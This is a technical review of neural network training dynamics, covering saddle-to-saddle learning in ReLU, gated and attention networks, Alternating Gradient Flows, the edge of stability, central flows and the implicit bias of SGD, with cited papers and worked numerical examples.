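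If the large weights already have the rank that the task requires, the loss drops quickly without a plateau, and the network still ends with low-rank weights. Here again, an exponential loss curve does not indicate lazy learning. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the strength of feature learning depends on how far the starting weights are from manifolds with few effective units.

### Networks without these stages

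Large random weights with no special structure are almost surely far from all the manifolds, so networks that start with them generally show no stages. Larger random weights shorten the plateaus and make training pass farther from the saddles, although at intermediate scales the solutions still become more complex roughly in order. A task that one unit can solve has no intermediate saddles, which is the case for every linear network with a single input or a single output.

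Two-layer tanh networks fail for a different reason. For tiny weights tanh is almost linear, so the units turn towards the strongest mode, as in a linear network. But doubling the input to tanh does not double its output, so units with proportional weights do not stay on a manifold with one effective unit. Without such a manifold to follow, the network is not led to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. The tanh network in the 2014 paper still approximately followed the linear formula, on a task that a linear network could also solve.

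Zhang and colleagues proved the results about embedded points and manifolds for networks of any depth built from such layers, but they analysed the motion only for two-layer networks, by approximating the equations near a saddle with simpler ones. They describe their argument that training then follows the manifolds as heuristic. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) noted in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that all the earlier theory they knew of for deep nonlinear networks worked by reducing the network to a deep linear one.

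Many deep networks did learn in stages in Zhang and colleagues' simulations. It is unclear which of their layers add a unit at each stage, or whether a network with skip connections might add whole layers instead. Zhang and colleagues also don't know whether their list of embedded points is complete. If it were, a plateau in the loss would mean that the network was computing a function that a narrower network could compute.

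## Beyond linear networks: ReLU, gating, attention and modular addition, 2018 to 2026

With squared error, a linear network's training depends on the data only through the correlation matrices M and C, and its modes grow separately if the starting weights are suitable. A nonlinearity removes both simplifications. Most of the progress on nonlinear networks since 2018 has come from finding cases where these networks still behave like linear ones, such as near the origin, on particular subsets of the examples, or when the data have a certain symmetry.

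### What a nonlinearity changes

Consider a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, in a network with a single output f. Gradient flow on half the summed squared error gives

τ dw/dt = a Σ (yₙ − fₙ) xₙ,  τ da/dt = Σ (yₙ − fₙ) w·xₙ

where both sums run only over the examples that activate the unit, those for which w·x is positive. Each unit therefore has its own version of the input-output correlation, which changes whenever the unit turns far enough to gain or lose an example. Two data sets with the same M and C can now produce different training runs, and there is no longer one set of modes for the whole network.

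In the earlier task of multiplying two inputs that are each +1 or −1, M is zero, so a linear network learns nothing. But a ReLU unit with w = (1, 0.5) is active only on (1, 1), whose target is 1, and (1, −1), whose target is −1. The correlation summed over those two inputs is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), so the unit learns.

### Units turn before they grow

When all the weights are tiny, f is negligible and units do not affect one another. If a and w also start with equal lengths, the conservation law of Du and colleagues keeps their lengths equal. Each unit's direction then changes at a rate that does not depend on its size, while its length grows exponentially. A unit that starts small enough therefore finishes turning long before it contributes noticeably to the output.

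In the multiplication task, suppose a unit has positive a and its w starts 5 degrees from the first input axis, on the side of (1, 1). Its correlation (0, 2) turns w towards (1, 1). If w turned past that direction, the unit would become inactive on (1, −1) and active on (−1, 1), which would push w back, so it stays at 45 degrees. With τ = 1, the turn takes 0.40 units of time, during which w becomes only 1.41 times as long. If a and the length of w both start at 0.001, the unit has half fitted the example (1, 1) at about t = 4.9. Starting both at 0.000001 delays this to t = 9.8 but leaves the turning time at 0.40.

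Almost every other unit also turns towards one of the four inputs. Units with positive outgoing weights turn towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those with negative ones towards (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A network with a thousand hidden units therefore has only four kinds of unit. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) described how units gather along a few directions in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. These directions depend on the data, not on the width of the network.

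In 2022, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion gave the first comprehensive analysis of training from start to finish, for orthogonal inputs. They proved that gradient flow from vanishingly small weights reaches zero loss and tends towards solutions with small weights. Their proof relies on units turning and growing at almost entirely separate times. Orthogonality is a strong assumption, since it allows no more examples than input dimensions. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) explains that units can turn and grow at the same time when inputs are correlated. The paper analyses one such case, in which a single "teacher" ReLU unit supplies the targets and all the inputs correlate with it. In the limit as the starting weights approach zero, every hidden unit that remains active ends up pointing in the teacher's direction.

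### When a ReLU network learns like a linear one

A bias is an adjustable constant added to a unit's input before the nonlinearity. Theorists often leave biases out to simplify the mathematics, and the consequences are larger than they look. A ReLU unit without a bias computes

max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2

The first term is linear and the second is even: it gives the same value for z and −z. A network with one hidden layer of such units therefore computes a linear function plus an even one. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) use this identity in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* to prove that the network can express an odd function, one whose output changes sign when its input does, only if that function is linear.

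They then show that such a network also trains like a linear one if the target is odd and the inputs are symmetric, with x and −x equally common. Suppose the units have already turned towards a single mode of strength s, and those with positive and negative outgoing weights have the same total strength. The even parts of their outputs cancel, and the network computes a linear function. Each unit is active on only half of the examples, so it receives half the gradient. With whitened inputs, the learned strength of the mode follows

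τ du/dt = u(s − u)

which is the 2014 equation without its factor of 2. The network learns exactly half as fast as a linear one. With s = 1 and u0 = 0.001, it reaches half strength at t = 6.91 instead of 3.45. Zhang and colleagues had already measured a slowdown of about two in earlier simulations with Gaussian inputs and a linear target.

Hajjar and Chizat (2022), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, had reached a similar conclusion for infinitely wide networks. If the target function is odd, the network evolves like a linear predictor, and its loss converges exponentially.

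This equivalence changes the interpretation of some earlier results about ReLU networks. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative signals instead of blocking them. On symmetric data that a straight boundary can separate, their networks converged to the linear classifier with the largest margin. Zhang and colleagues point out that linear networks were already known to do this. They also warn against the accompanying suggestion to make data symmetric by adding a copy of each example with the signs of its input and label flipped. If the task requires a curved boundary, the extra copies can prevent the network from learning a task it might otherwise have learned.

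The equivalence does not apply to the multiplication task because its target is even. Zhang and colleagues find that on this task the network behaves like several independent linear networks, consistent with the four groups of units above. Deeper networks without biases can express some nonlinear odd functions, but doubling the input still doubles the output. When the target is linear, their weights take on a low-rank form like that of deep linear networks.

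Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, examined the reverse case, in which only the biases train. Changing a unit's bias changes the output in proportion to the unit's outgoing weight, but only on examples that activate the unit. As long as no unit switches on or off for any example, training is therefore an ordinary linear least-squares problem whose features are the patterns of active units. The fraction of units that switch goes to zero as the network widens. In narrower networks, switching noticeably affected training.

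### Gates and the race between pathways

A ReLU unit multiplies its signal by a gate that is 1 or 0. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen separated the gate from the signal in 2022 with gated deep linear networks, in which the researcher specifies which parts of an otherwise linear network are switched on for each example. The network can compute nonlinear functions, but each pathway from input to output is linear and has its own M, computed from the examples for which it is open. If the correlation matrices share their input directions and the weights have aligned with them, every pathway splits into modes much as in the 2014 solution.

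The pathways then compete to reduce the same error, and the fastest one leaves little for the others to learn. Pathways that share weights learn faster. Suppose K pathways, each with its own output and a mode of strength s, share a first-layer weight b but have separate second-layer weights a₁ to a_K. Near zero, b grows at the rate s(a₁ + … + a_K)/τ and each a at the rate sb/τ, so they all grow exponentially at the rate s√K/τ. Four pathways that share their first layer therefore grow twice as fast as one alone.

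Jarvis and colleagues used these networks to predict what a ReLU network will learn. Their first task adds a third input to the multiplication task, equal to Δ times the target. For any Δ above zero, a linear boundary on this input alone classifies the examples. One candidate gating has two pathways, one open for the two positive examples and the other for the two negative ones. The first two inputs cancel within each pair, which leaves each pathway with a mode of strength Δ/2 when the loss is averaged over the four examples. The other candidate has one pathway per example, each with a mode of strength √(2 + Δ²)/4. The table gives the time a mode takes to grow a thousandfold, with τ = 1.

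| Δ | Two pathways (linear boundary) | Four pathways (nonlinear boundary) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.82 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

The two gated networks learn equally fast at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82. In simulations with 128 hidden units, the ReLU network's loss followed that of whichever gated network was faster. So for Δ between 0 and 0.82, the ReLU network learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked. The growth rates predict this result, but a general preference for simple functions would not.

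In their main task, the network must output an object's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties are the same in every context and others apply in only one. The ReLU network behaved like a gated network with one pathway that was always open and three that were each open in two contexts, rather than one with a separate module for each context. The shared pathways produced wrong answers that others had to cancel, but reusing them made learning faster. Reuse increased with the number of contexts and hidden layers.

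The weak point of this method is the choice of gates. A matching gated network always exists, because the gates can be copied from the trained ReLU network, but the copy explains nothing unless its gates form only a few distinct patterns. Jarvis and colleagues found the patterns for their first task by intuition and proposed a simple clustering procedure for other cases. For the context task, they proved that the matching gated network is unique.

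### Alternating Gradient Flows

The gated analysis requires knowing the gates in advance. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, proposed an algorithm that predicts which features a network with one hidden layer will learn and when. It applies to training from small weights and to any activation function that is zero at zero.

The algorithm divides the hidden units into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. The utility of a dormant unit is the average, over the data, of its output times the error that the active units leave. Let θ be the unit's weights as one list and |θ| its length. The utility is proportional to |θ|^κ for a small unit, where κ is 2 for a linear or ReLU unit and 3 for a unit that squares its input. If U is the utility of the same unit scaled to length 1, the length grows as

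d|θ|/dt = κ|θ|^(κ−1) U

while the direction moves uphill on U. All units start dormant, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Each dormant unit turns independently to increase its utility, while the active units stay fixed.
2. The first dormant unit whose length reaches 1 becomes active.
3. All the active units together follow gradient flow until the loss stops falling. A unit that returns to zero becomes dormant again.
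4. The new error defines new utilities for the dormant units, which continue from the lengths and directions they had.

It stops when no dormant units remain or the loss is at a local minimum. The first step corresponds to a plateau and the third to a drop, which the algorithm treats as instantaneous.

In a linear network, the utility for a mode of strength s peaks at U = s/2, when the unit points along that mode. The jump then comes at t = ln(1/|θ₀|)/s, where θ₀ is the starting value. For the task with strengths 3 and 1 and u0 = 0.000001, this gives jumps at 2.19 and 6.56, compared with half-learning times of 2.49 and 6.91 from the exact solution. As u0 shrinks, the waits get longer but these differences stay the same, so the relative error tends to zero. The predicted losses of 5, 0.5 and 0 equal those at the saddles and the global minimum.

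Kunin and colleagues proved that the algorithm matches gradient flow for two-layer diagonal linear networks. As the starting weights go to zero, it produces the same sequence of saddles and jump times as in Pesme and Flammarion's theorem. They conjecture that it also matches gradient flow for fully connected linear networks. In these networks the algorithm tracks perpendicular directions instead of hidden units, because the saddles mix the units together. It then reduces to the greedy low-rank learning of Li and colleagues. The conjecture also gives jump times for correlated inputs, and these agreed well with simulations whether or not C and M had matching input directions. There is no proof yet for other networks, and the algorithm does not yet cover networks with more than one hidden layer.

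### Modular addition

Kunin and colleagues also applied the algorithm to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at p, as hours do on a clock. Researchers studying the internals of trained networks had found that the networks solve this task with waves, but had not explained why the waves appear or in what order.

The network in this analysis receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1. It represents each number by a fixed list x of p values, cyclically shifted by that number of places, and must produce x shifted by a + b places. Any such list is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, called its Fourier components, and the coefficient of each frequency measures how much of that frequency the list contains. Each hidden unit computes an inner product with each of the two shifted lists, adds the two products and squares the sum.

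If a unit's weights are themselves waves of one frequency, the two inner products are cosines of angles proportional to a and b. Squaring their sum produces twice their product, and

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The first term on the right depends only on a + b, as the task requires. When six or more units share a frequency, some choices of their phases make all the other terms cancel.

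For dormant units, the only local maxima of the utility are waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient. Almost every unit therefore aligns with that frequency first, whatever its starting weights. Once a group of units has learned it, the utility loses that frequency but otherwise keeps the same form, so the remaining units align with the frequency that has the next largest coefficient. The maximum utility is proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so the wait before units learn a frequency rises steeply as its coefficient gets smaller.

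Kunin and colleagues tested this with p = 20, 18 hidden units and a list whose frequencies 1, 3 and 5 have coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The loss on each plateau is the sum of the squared coefficients not yet learned, divided by p. The waits are calculated on the assumption that the dormant units have equal length and have already turned.

| Frequencies learned | Loss | Wait for the next frequency, relative to the first |
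|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 64 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | none |

The simulated network learned the frequencies in this order, and its units formed groups by frequency, with different phases. A numerical run of the algorithm closely matched the training.

The analysis assumes that a whole group of units activates at once, although the algorithm activates them one at a time, and the formula for the waiting times gives only a lower bound. More importantly, the theory predicts no learning order for the usual version of the task, which represents each number by a list with a single 1. The Fourier coefficients of such a list all have the same size, so nothing ranks one above another. The network also trains on every pair of numbers, so there are no unseen pairs on which grokking could appear.

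### One drop or many in linear attention

An attention layer, the central part of a transformer, combines information from different positions in a sequence. Each of its heads has key and query weights, which determine how strongly one position influences another, and value weights, which determine what information the first position passes on. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the function that normally turns these influences into proportions.

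Researchers often study such layers on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each sequence contains N examples xₙ with outputs yₙ = β·xₙ, followed by a new input x whose output the model must predict. Every sequence has a new β, so the model cannot memorise one. From suitable starting weights, the prediction reduces to

ŷ = Σₕ Vₕ (zᵀKₕ)(Qₕᵀx),  with z = Σₙ yₙxₙ

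where h runs over the heads, Vₕ is a number, and Kₕ and Qₕ are vectors.

Many analyses replace the product KₕQₕᵀ with a single matrix Uₕ. This changes how the network learns, even though the two versions can compute the same predictions if there are enough heads. With merged weights, the prediction is Σₕ Vₕ zᵀUₕx, which is a linear network with one hidden layer and one output. Its inputs are the products of the entries of z and x. Because it has one output, its M has a single row and only one mode, so there are no intermediate saddles. From small weights, its loss therefore has one long plateau and one abrupt drop.

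With separate weights, each head multiplies three trainable factors and κ is 3. Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe showed in 2025 that the loss then falls in stages, and Alternating Gradient Flows reproduces their result. Every dormant head turns its key and query towards the input direction with the largest variance that no active head has learned. One head reaches full size first, learns that direction, and leaves the rest to compete for the next. If λₖ is the variance along the k-th direction and T the sum of all the variances, learning it lowers the loss by

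½Nλₖ² / [T + (N + 1)λₖ]

For three directions with variances 4, 2 and 1 and N = 10 examples, the plateaus are:

| Directions learned | Loss with separate weights |
|---|---|
| None | 3.50 |
| First | 1.93 |
| First and second | 1.24 |
| All three | 0.96 |

The model with merged weights goes from 3.50 to 0.96 without the plateaus in between. Neither model reaches zero, because ten examples do not determine β well enough for a predictor of this form. The two models can do the same things once training finishes, but if training stops early, the model with separate weights has learned to use only some input directions and ignores the others.

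In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when each example appears only once and the input dimension d is very large. They compared training an attention matrix S directly with training its factors, using either S = WWᵀ or S = UVᵀ. Direct training can remain stuck in a state that contains no information about the target. With S = WWᵀ, the network escapes under mild conditions after about d² log d examples. With separate factors U and V, the average attention score first changes quickly, and the network's ability to learn on this scale then depends on whether that change breaks the initial symmetry. Unlike most earlier theory, this analysis covers attention matrices whose rank grows with d. It requires an infinite set of coupled equations, but a finite subset approximates the motion with an error that falls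 exponentially with the number of equations included.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

A deep network with small starting weights begins near the saddle at the origin, as in the linear case. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyses how a ReLU network with L weight matrices leaves this saddle. Near the origin, multiplying all the weights by a constant c multiplies the change in the loss from its value at the origin by c^L. The vector θ of all the weights then changes direction at a rate proportional to |θ|^(L−2) and length at a rate proportional to |θ|^(L−1). When the weights are small, the direction therefore changes much faster than the length, so the early turning found in shallow networks extends to any depth.

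The weights approach an escape direction, along which they grow without changing direction. In a deep linear network, every weight matrix has rank one along the fastest escape direction. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot proved that in a ReLU network this holds approximately for the later layers. In layer ℓ, the ratio of any other singular value to the first falls as ℓ^(−1/4). The later layers also become nearly linear, because almost all the inputs to their ReLUs are positive. The first layers can have higher rank. For a small data set constructed in the paper, the first matrix has rank two and the rest have rank one.

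The bound is weak at practical depths. It contains a constant that depends on the data, and even if that constant is 1, the bound is informative only beyond layer 81. It also describes the fastest escape direction, but a network started at random may escape along a slower one. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that after the first escape, the network visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the network's function could be computed.

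### How many layers start small

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first escape takes for smooth activation functions such as tanh. They let the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. Near the origin the network is almost linear, and the r small layers grow together. If w is their common size, then in the simplest case

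dw/dt = kΓw^(r−1)

where k is the product of the ordinary-sized weights and Γ is the length of the average of y times x over the data. The table shows the time for w to reach 0.1 when kΓ = 1.

| Small layers r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | constant |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | logarithmic |
| 3 | 90 | 990 | 1/ε |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 | 1/ε² |

These are the waiting times of deep linear networks with r in place of the total depth L. A network with ten layers, two of which start small, has only a logarithmic delay. Width, the remaining depth and the choice of activation function change the escape time only by a constant factor.

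The proof is difficult mainly because smooth activation functions do not conserve the balance between layers. Rawal and DeWeese derived an exact formula for the drift, which depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the activation function, σ′ its slope and z a unit's input. This quantity is zero for linear and ReLU units. For tanh it is about −⅔z³ when z is small, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1, so the layers stay close to balanced throughout the first escape.

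Γ can be computed from any data set before training. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Rawal and DeWeese used one measurement to fix the constant factor, then predicted the escape times for other targets, other starting scales and the second data set. The predictions agreed closely with the simulations and also held for ordinary gradient descent and small random batches. Because these tests include real images and deep nonlinear networks, they are stronger evidence than most comparisons in this field, though only for the first plateau.

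### Several features can leave together

Rawal and DeWeese also studied what the network learns during the escape when the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, each depending on one direction of the input. If the output is a single number, all the features grow together in fixed proportions, rather than in separate escapes, strongest first, as the analogy with linear networks might suggest. This happens because the average of y times x is one vector, however many features contribute to it, and the network grows along that vector's direction.

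For whitened inputs and two features along perpendicular directions with strengths 3 and 1, the network's overlaps with the features keep a ratio of 3 to 1 during the escape. By contrast, in a linear network with two outputs, modes of strengths 3 and 1, and u0 = 0.001, the learned strengths have a ratio of almost 50 to 1 at t = 1. The number of stages at this point thus depends on the rank of the input-output correlation, not the number of features in the target. A linear network with one output also has a single escape, so the nonlinearity is not the cause.

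The features' contributions add as vectors, so they can also cancel. Two equally strong contributions give a Γ about eight times smaller at an angle of 170 degrees than at 90 degrees, so the escape takes about eight times as long. Across 18 conditions, predictions from Γ had an average error of 0.8 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for predictions from the sum of the contributions' lengths. If the contributions cancel completely, as in the multiplication task, Γ is zero and the theory makes no prediction. Any escape then depends on higher-order terms and has a different timescale.

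Learning may still proceed in stages after a joint first escape. The network has so far learned only the part of the target that a linear function can capture, and it may still learn the features one at a time as it fits the nonlinear remainder. The same argument does not apply directly to the next plateau, because the r small layers have grown mainly along one direction and may still be almost zero along the others. With several outputs, the input-output correlation can have several modes, so separate escapes may occur from the start, but Rawal and DeWeese have not yet extended their theory to that case.

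## Finite steps, noise and other optimisers: where the continuous limit fails, 2021 to 2026

Unlike gradient flow, real training takes finite steps, usually computes each one from a small random batch, and often uses an optimiser other than gradient descent. Small steps only slightly change the results described so far. But if the step size exceeds a threshold set by the curvature of the loss, gradient descent can't settle where the flow ends, and full-batch training of ordinary networks usually reaches that threshold.

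### The stability threshold

In the first section's parabola example, each step of gradient descent multiplied the error by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weight jumps over the minimum and lands farther away each time. With many weights, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On a quadratic loss, the error along each eigenvector evolves independently, so descent diverges if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/η.

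Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1 in two directions. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the errors in these directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. With a step size of 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the run diverges even though the error in the low-curvature direction still shrinks.

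The two-weight loss ½(s − ab)² isn't quadratic, but near a minimum it is close to it. Where ab = s, its Hessian has the rows (b², s) and (s, a²). One eigenvalue is zero, along the curve of minima, and the other is a² + b². In terms of the imbalance λ = a² − b², which gradient flow conserves, the sharpness is

a² + b² = √(λ² + 4s²)

For s = 1 and λ = 3, the sharpness is about 3.61. The flow ends at a = 1.82 and b = 0.55, but gradient descent with a step size η above 2/3.61 ≈ 0.55 can't settle there unless it lands exactly on the minimum. It can settle only at minima where a and b are closer in size, which are less sharp. The flattest is a = b = 1, with a sharpness of 2, so no minimum is stable if η is greater than 1.

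### How finite steps reduce the imbalance

Gradient descent can reach those flatter minima because each finite step, as noted earlier, multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²e², where e = s − ab is the error. The same step changes the error to exactly

e(1 − η(a² + b²) − η²e·ab)

With η = 0.01, a run from a = √3 and b = 0 loses only about 0.16 per cent of its imbalance in total. Above the threshold, however, the error keeps growing, and the imbalance shrinks faster as the error grows. The table shows a run with η = 0.6, where the threshold is 3.33. The run starts next to the flow's endpoint, with an error of 0.01.

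| Step | Error e | Imbalance λ | Sharpness of the minimum with this imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 3.00 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 2.99 | 3.60 |
| 20 | 0.179 | 2.89 | 3.51 |
| 26 | 0.242 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| 30 | 0.181 | 2.45 | 3.16 |
| 40 | 0.040 | 2.35 | 3.08 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.34 | 3.08 |

The error changes sign at every step and at first grows by about 16 per cent each time. By step 26 it has pushed the weights to a part of the valley that is flat enough for this step size, and the oscillation dies away. The run converges, but to a = 1.65 and b = 0.61.

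A run with the same step size from a = √3 and b = 0 starts with a much larger error. It loses more than half of its imbalance in three steps and ends with a sharpness of only 2.32, far below the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that the sharpness of real networks ends just below 2/η, whereas matrix factorisation and other well-understood problems often leave a larger gap. They constructed a different simple function whose sharpness ends close to the threshold, and proved why.

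### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness of real networks throughout full-batch training. One of their main examples is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it almost always rose, which they call progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it eventually reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as they would on a quadratic loss, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

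On a quadratic loss the run would have diverged. Instead, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, while the loss went up and down over short periods and fell over long ones. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They also let a network reach the edge of stability and then cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. The step size therefore limits a rise in sharpness that would otherwise continue.

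They found the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, for both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also appeared in a transformer trained on text, a deep linear network trained on random data, and three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, the sharpness levelled off at the corresponding higher threshold of (2 + 2β)/η. Sharpness rose less in wider networks, as one would expect from lazy learning, and also in shallower networks and on easier tasks. With cross-entropy, it usually fell at the end of training.

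Avoiding the edge of stability can require far more training steps. Training a VGG network with batch normalisation by a close numerical approximation to gradient flow raised its sharpness from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of η = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

In many of the networks, gradient descent at any step size η closely followed gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η. This was not the case for the transformer and the deep linear network, so sharpness below this threshold does not guarantee that descent follows the flow. For the deep linear network, the reason may be the downward curvature near saddles, which amplifies small differences between the two paths.

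Nobody knew in general why the sharpness rises. The two-weight network shows a mild version of the effect. On a balanced path with s = 1, the sharpness is 1 near the origin, falls to 0.5 as the mode grows, and then rises to 2. In a balanced linear network with several modes, the final sharpness is 2s₁, which depends only on the strongest mode. The 350-fold increase in the VGG network must have other causes.

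### Correcting the flow for small steps

One way to repair the continuous description is to change the loss. In 2021 Barrett and Dherin proposed a modified loss Ẽ whose gradient flow follows gradient descent more closely. Over a time η, the flow moves the weights by −η∇Ẽ + ½η²H∇E, up to terms of order η³, where H is the Hessian. A step of gradient descent moves them by −η∇E. The two agree if ∇Ẽ = ∇E + ½ηH∇E. Since 2H∇E is the gradient of |∇E|², the modified loss is

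Ẽ = E + (η/4)|∇E|²

The extra term penalises large gradients. For the two-weight network, the modified flow gives dλ/dt = −ηe²λ. Over one step, this reproduces the factor 1 − η²e² to leading order, so the modified flow predicts how finite steps break the conservation law. In the parabola example with h = 1 and η = 0.5, gradient descent leaves 25 per cent of the error after one unit of time, the modified flow 29 per cent and gradient flow 37 per cent.

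Above the threshold, the correction points in the wrong direction. With h = 1 and η = 2.1, the error of gradient descent grows by 10 per cent per step, while the modified flow predicts that it shrinks by almost 99 per cent. Gradient descent jumps across the minimum at each step, which a smooth flow on a parabola can't do. Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the modified flow on neural networks in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). It approximated gradient descent slightly better than gradient flow did while training was stable, but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

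The bounds of Elkabetz and Cohen from the first section limit the distance between gradient descent and the unmodified flow. Such bounds grow exponentially with time, at a rate set by the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, and they usually overestimate the distance.

The balanced two-weight network with s = 1 shows how pessimistic bounds on the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow can be. If both weights start at 0.001, they take about 6.9 units of time to grow to order 1. A bound that assumes the saddle's curvature of −1 throughout this period allows an early error to grow a thousandfold. With η = 0.01, the gap never exceeds about 0.012 in either weight. Cohen, Damian and colleagues report that such bounds are also much too pessimistic for real networks, and that the close fit between descent and flow below the threshold still lacks a theoretical explanation.

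### Central flows

To describe training at the edge of stability, Cohen, Damian and colleagues average over the oscillations. Let h be the sharpness, v the unit eigenvector of the sharpest direction, and w the average position of the weights. If the weights are currently at w + xv, the gradient there is approximately

∇E + xhv + ½x²∇h

The middle term drives the oscillation, and it averages out because x is as often positive as negative. The last term doesn't average out, because x² is never negative. Every oscillation therefore moves the weights a little towards lower sharpness, an effect that Damian and others had already analysed for a single unstable direction. If σ² is the average of x², the average position follows

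dw/dt = −(∇E + ½σ²∇h)

This is the central flow. Requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η gives σ² = −2∇h·∇E/|∇h|². When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At 2/η, the weights follow the part of the gradient that leaves the sharpness unchanged.

The two-weight network allows a check on the averaging. At a minimum of the loss, the last term of the expansion removes a fraction 2ηx² of the imbalance per step. An oscillation of size x produces a squared error of e² = hx². At the threshold h = 2/η, the fraction 2ηx² therefore equals η²e², which matches the exact law.

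The main illustration was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The researchers trained it on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900, and by about step 3,600 a second eigenvalue had also reached 200, so the weights oscillated in two directions at once. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow in weight space throughout, while its distance from gradient flow kept growing. The predicted σ² matched the measured size of the oscillations. The central flow's own loss falls smoothly, and the oscillations account for the rest of the observed loss.

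Central flows derived for RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, predicted smoothed loss curves accurately on several architectures. The derivations are informal, so the evidence for them is this numerical agreement, and they cover only full-batch training. Unlike the 2014 formula, a central flow has to be computed numerically from the network's actual curvature, and it doesn't predict in advance which parts of a task the network will learn first.

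### What minibatch noise changes

Most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Cohen, Kaur and colleagues observed that under SGD the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. Theorists have made more progress on diagonal linear networks, where finite steps and noise act through the same quantity.

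In the two-layer diagonal network, βᵢ = vᵢ² − wᵢ², and gradient flow conserves each product vᵢwᵢ. The smaller this product is, the closer the final solution is to the sparse one. A finite step multiplies vᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and wᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ, so it multiplies the product by

1 − 4η²gᵢ²

Finite steps therefore have the same effect as smaller starting weights, but the effect differs between inputs. In the earlier example with inputs (2, 1) and target 2, g₁ is always twice g₂. With w₀ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the first product falls by about 60 per cent during training and the second by 20 per cent. This puts the useful first weight at a disadvantage, so the network ends at (0.943, 0.113), which is slightly less sparse than the flow's solution of (0.952, 0.097).

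Noise spreads the shrinkage more evenly across the products. For instance, if two examples have inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the same target of 1, only the first coordinate matters. While β₂ is zero, both examples have the same error r. Their contributions to g₂ cancel in the full-batch gradient, so only the first product shrinks. With batches of one example, g₂ is r or −r, so its square is r² at every step and both products shrink equally. A uniformly smaller start favours sparse solutions. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion reached this conclusion in 2021 using gradient flow with added noise, and found that the benefit is larger when the loss falls more slowly. The noise disappears once the network fits every example, so the total shrinkage is finite.

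Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended this analysis to any number of layers. They proved that gradient descent ends exactly where gradient flow would end from a shifted starting point, with a shift at most proportional to the largest step size. For two layers, the logarithm of each starting strength shifts by about −4η² times the sum of all the squared slopes, which is the shrinkage described above. Their result for SGD has the same form and holds with probability 1. Earlier proofs for deeper networks tracked the flow using Euler's method and needed exponentially small steps. Their proof permits a step size that falls only as 1/L², where L is the number of layers.

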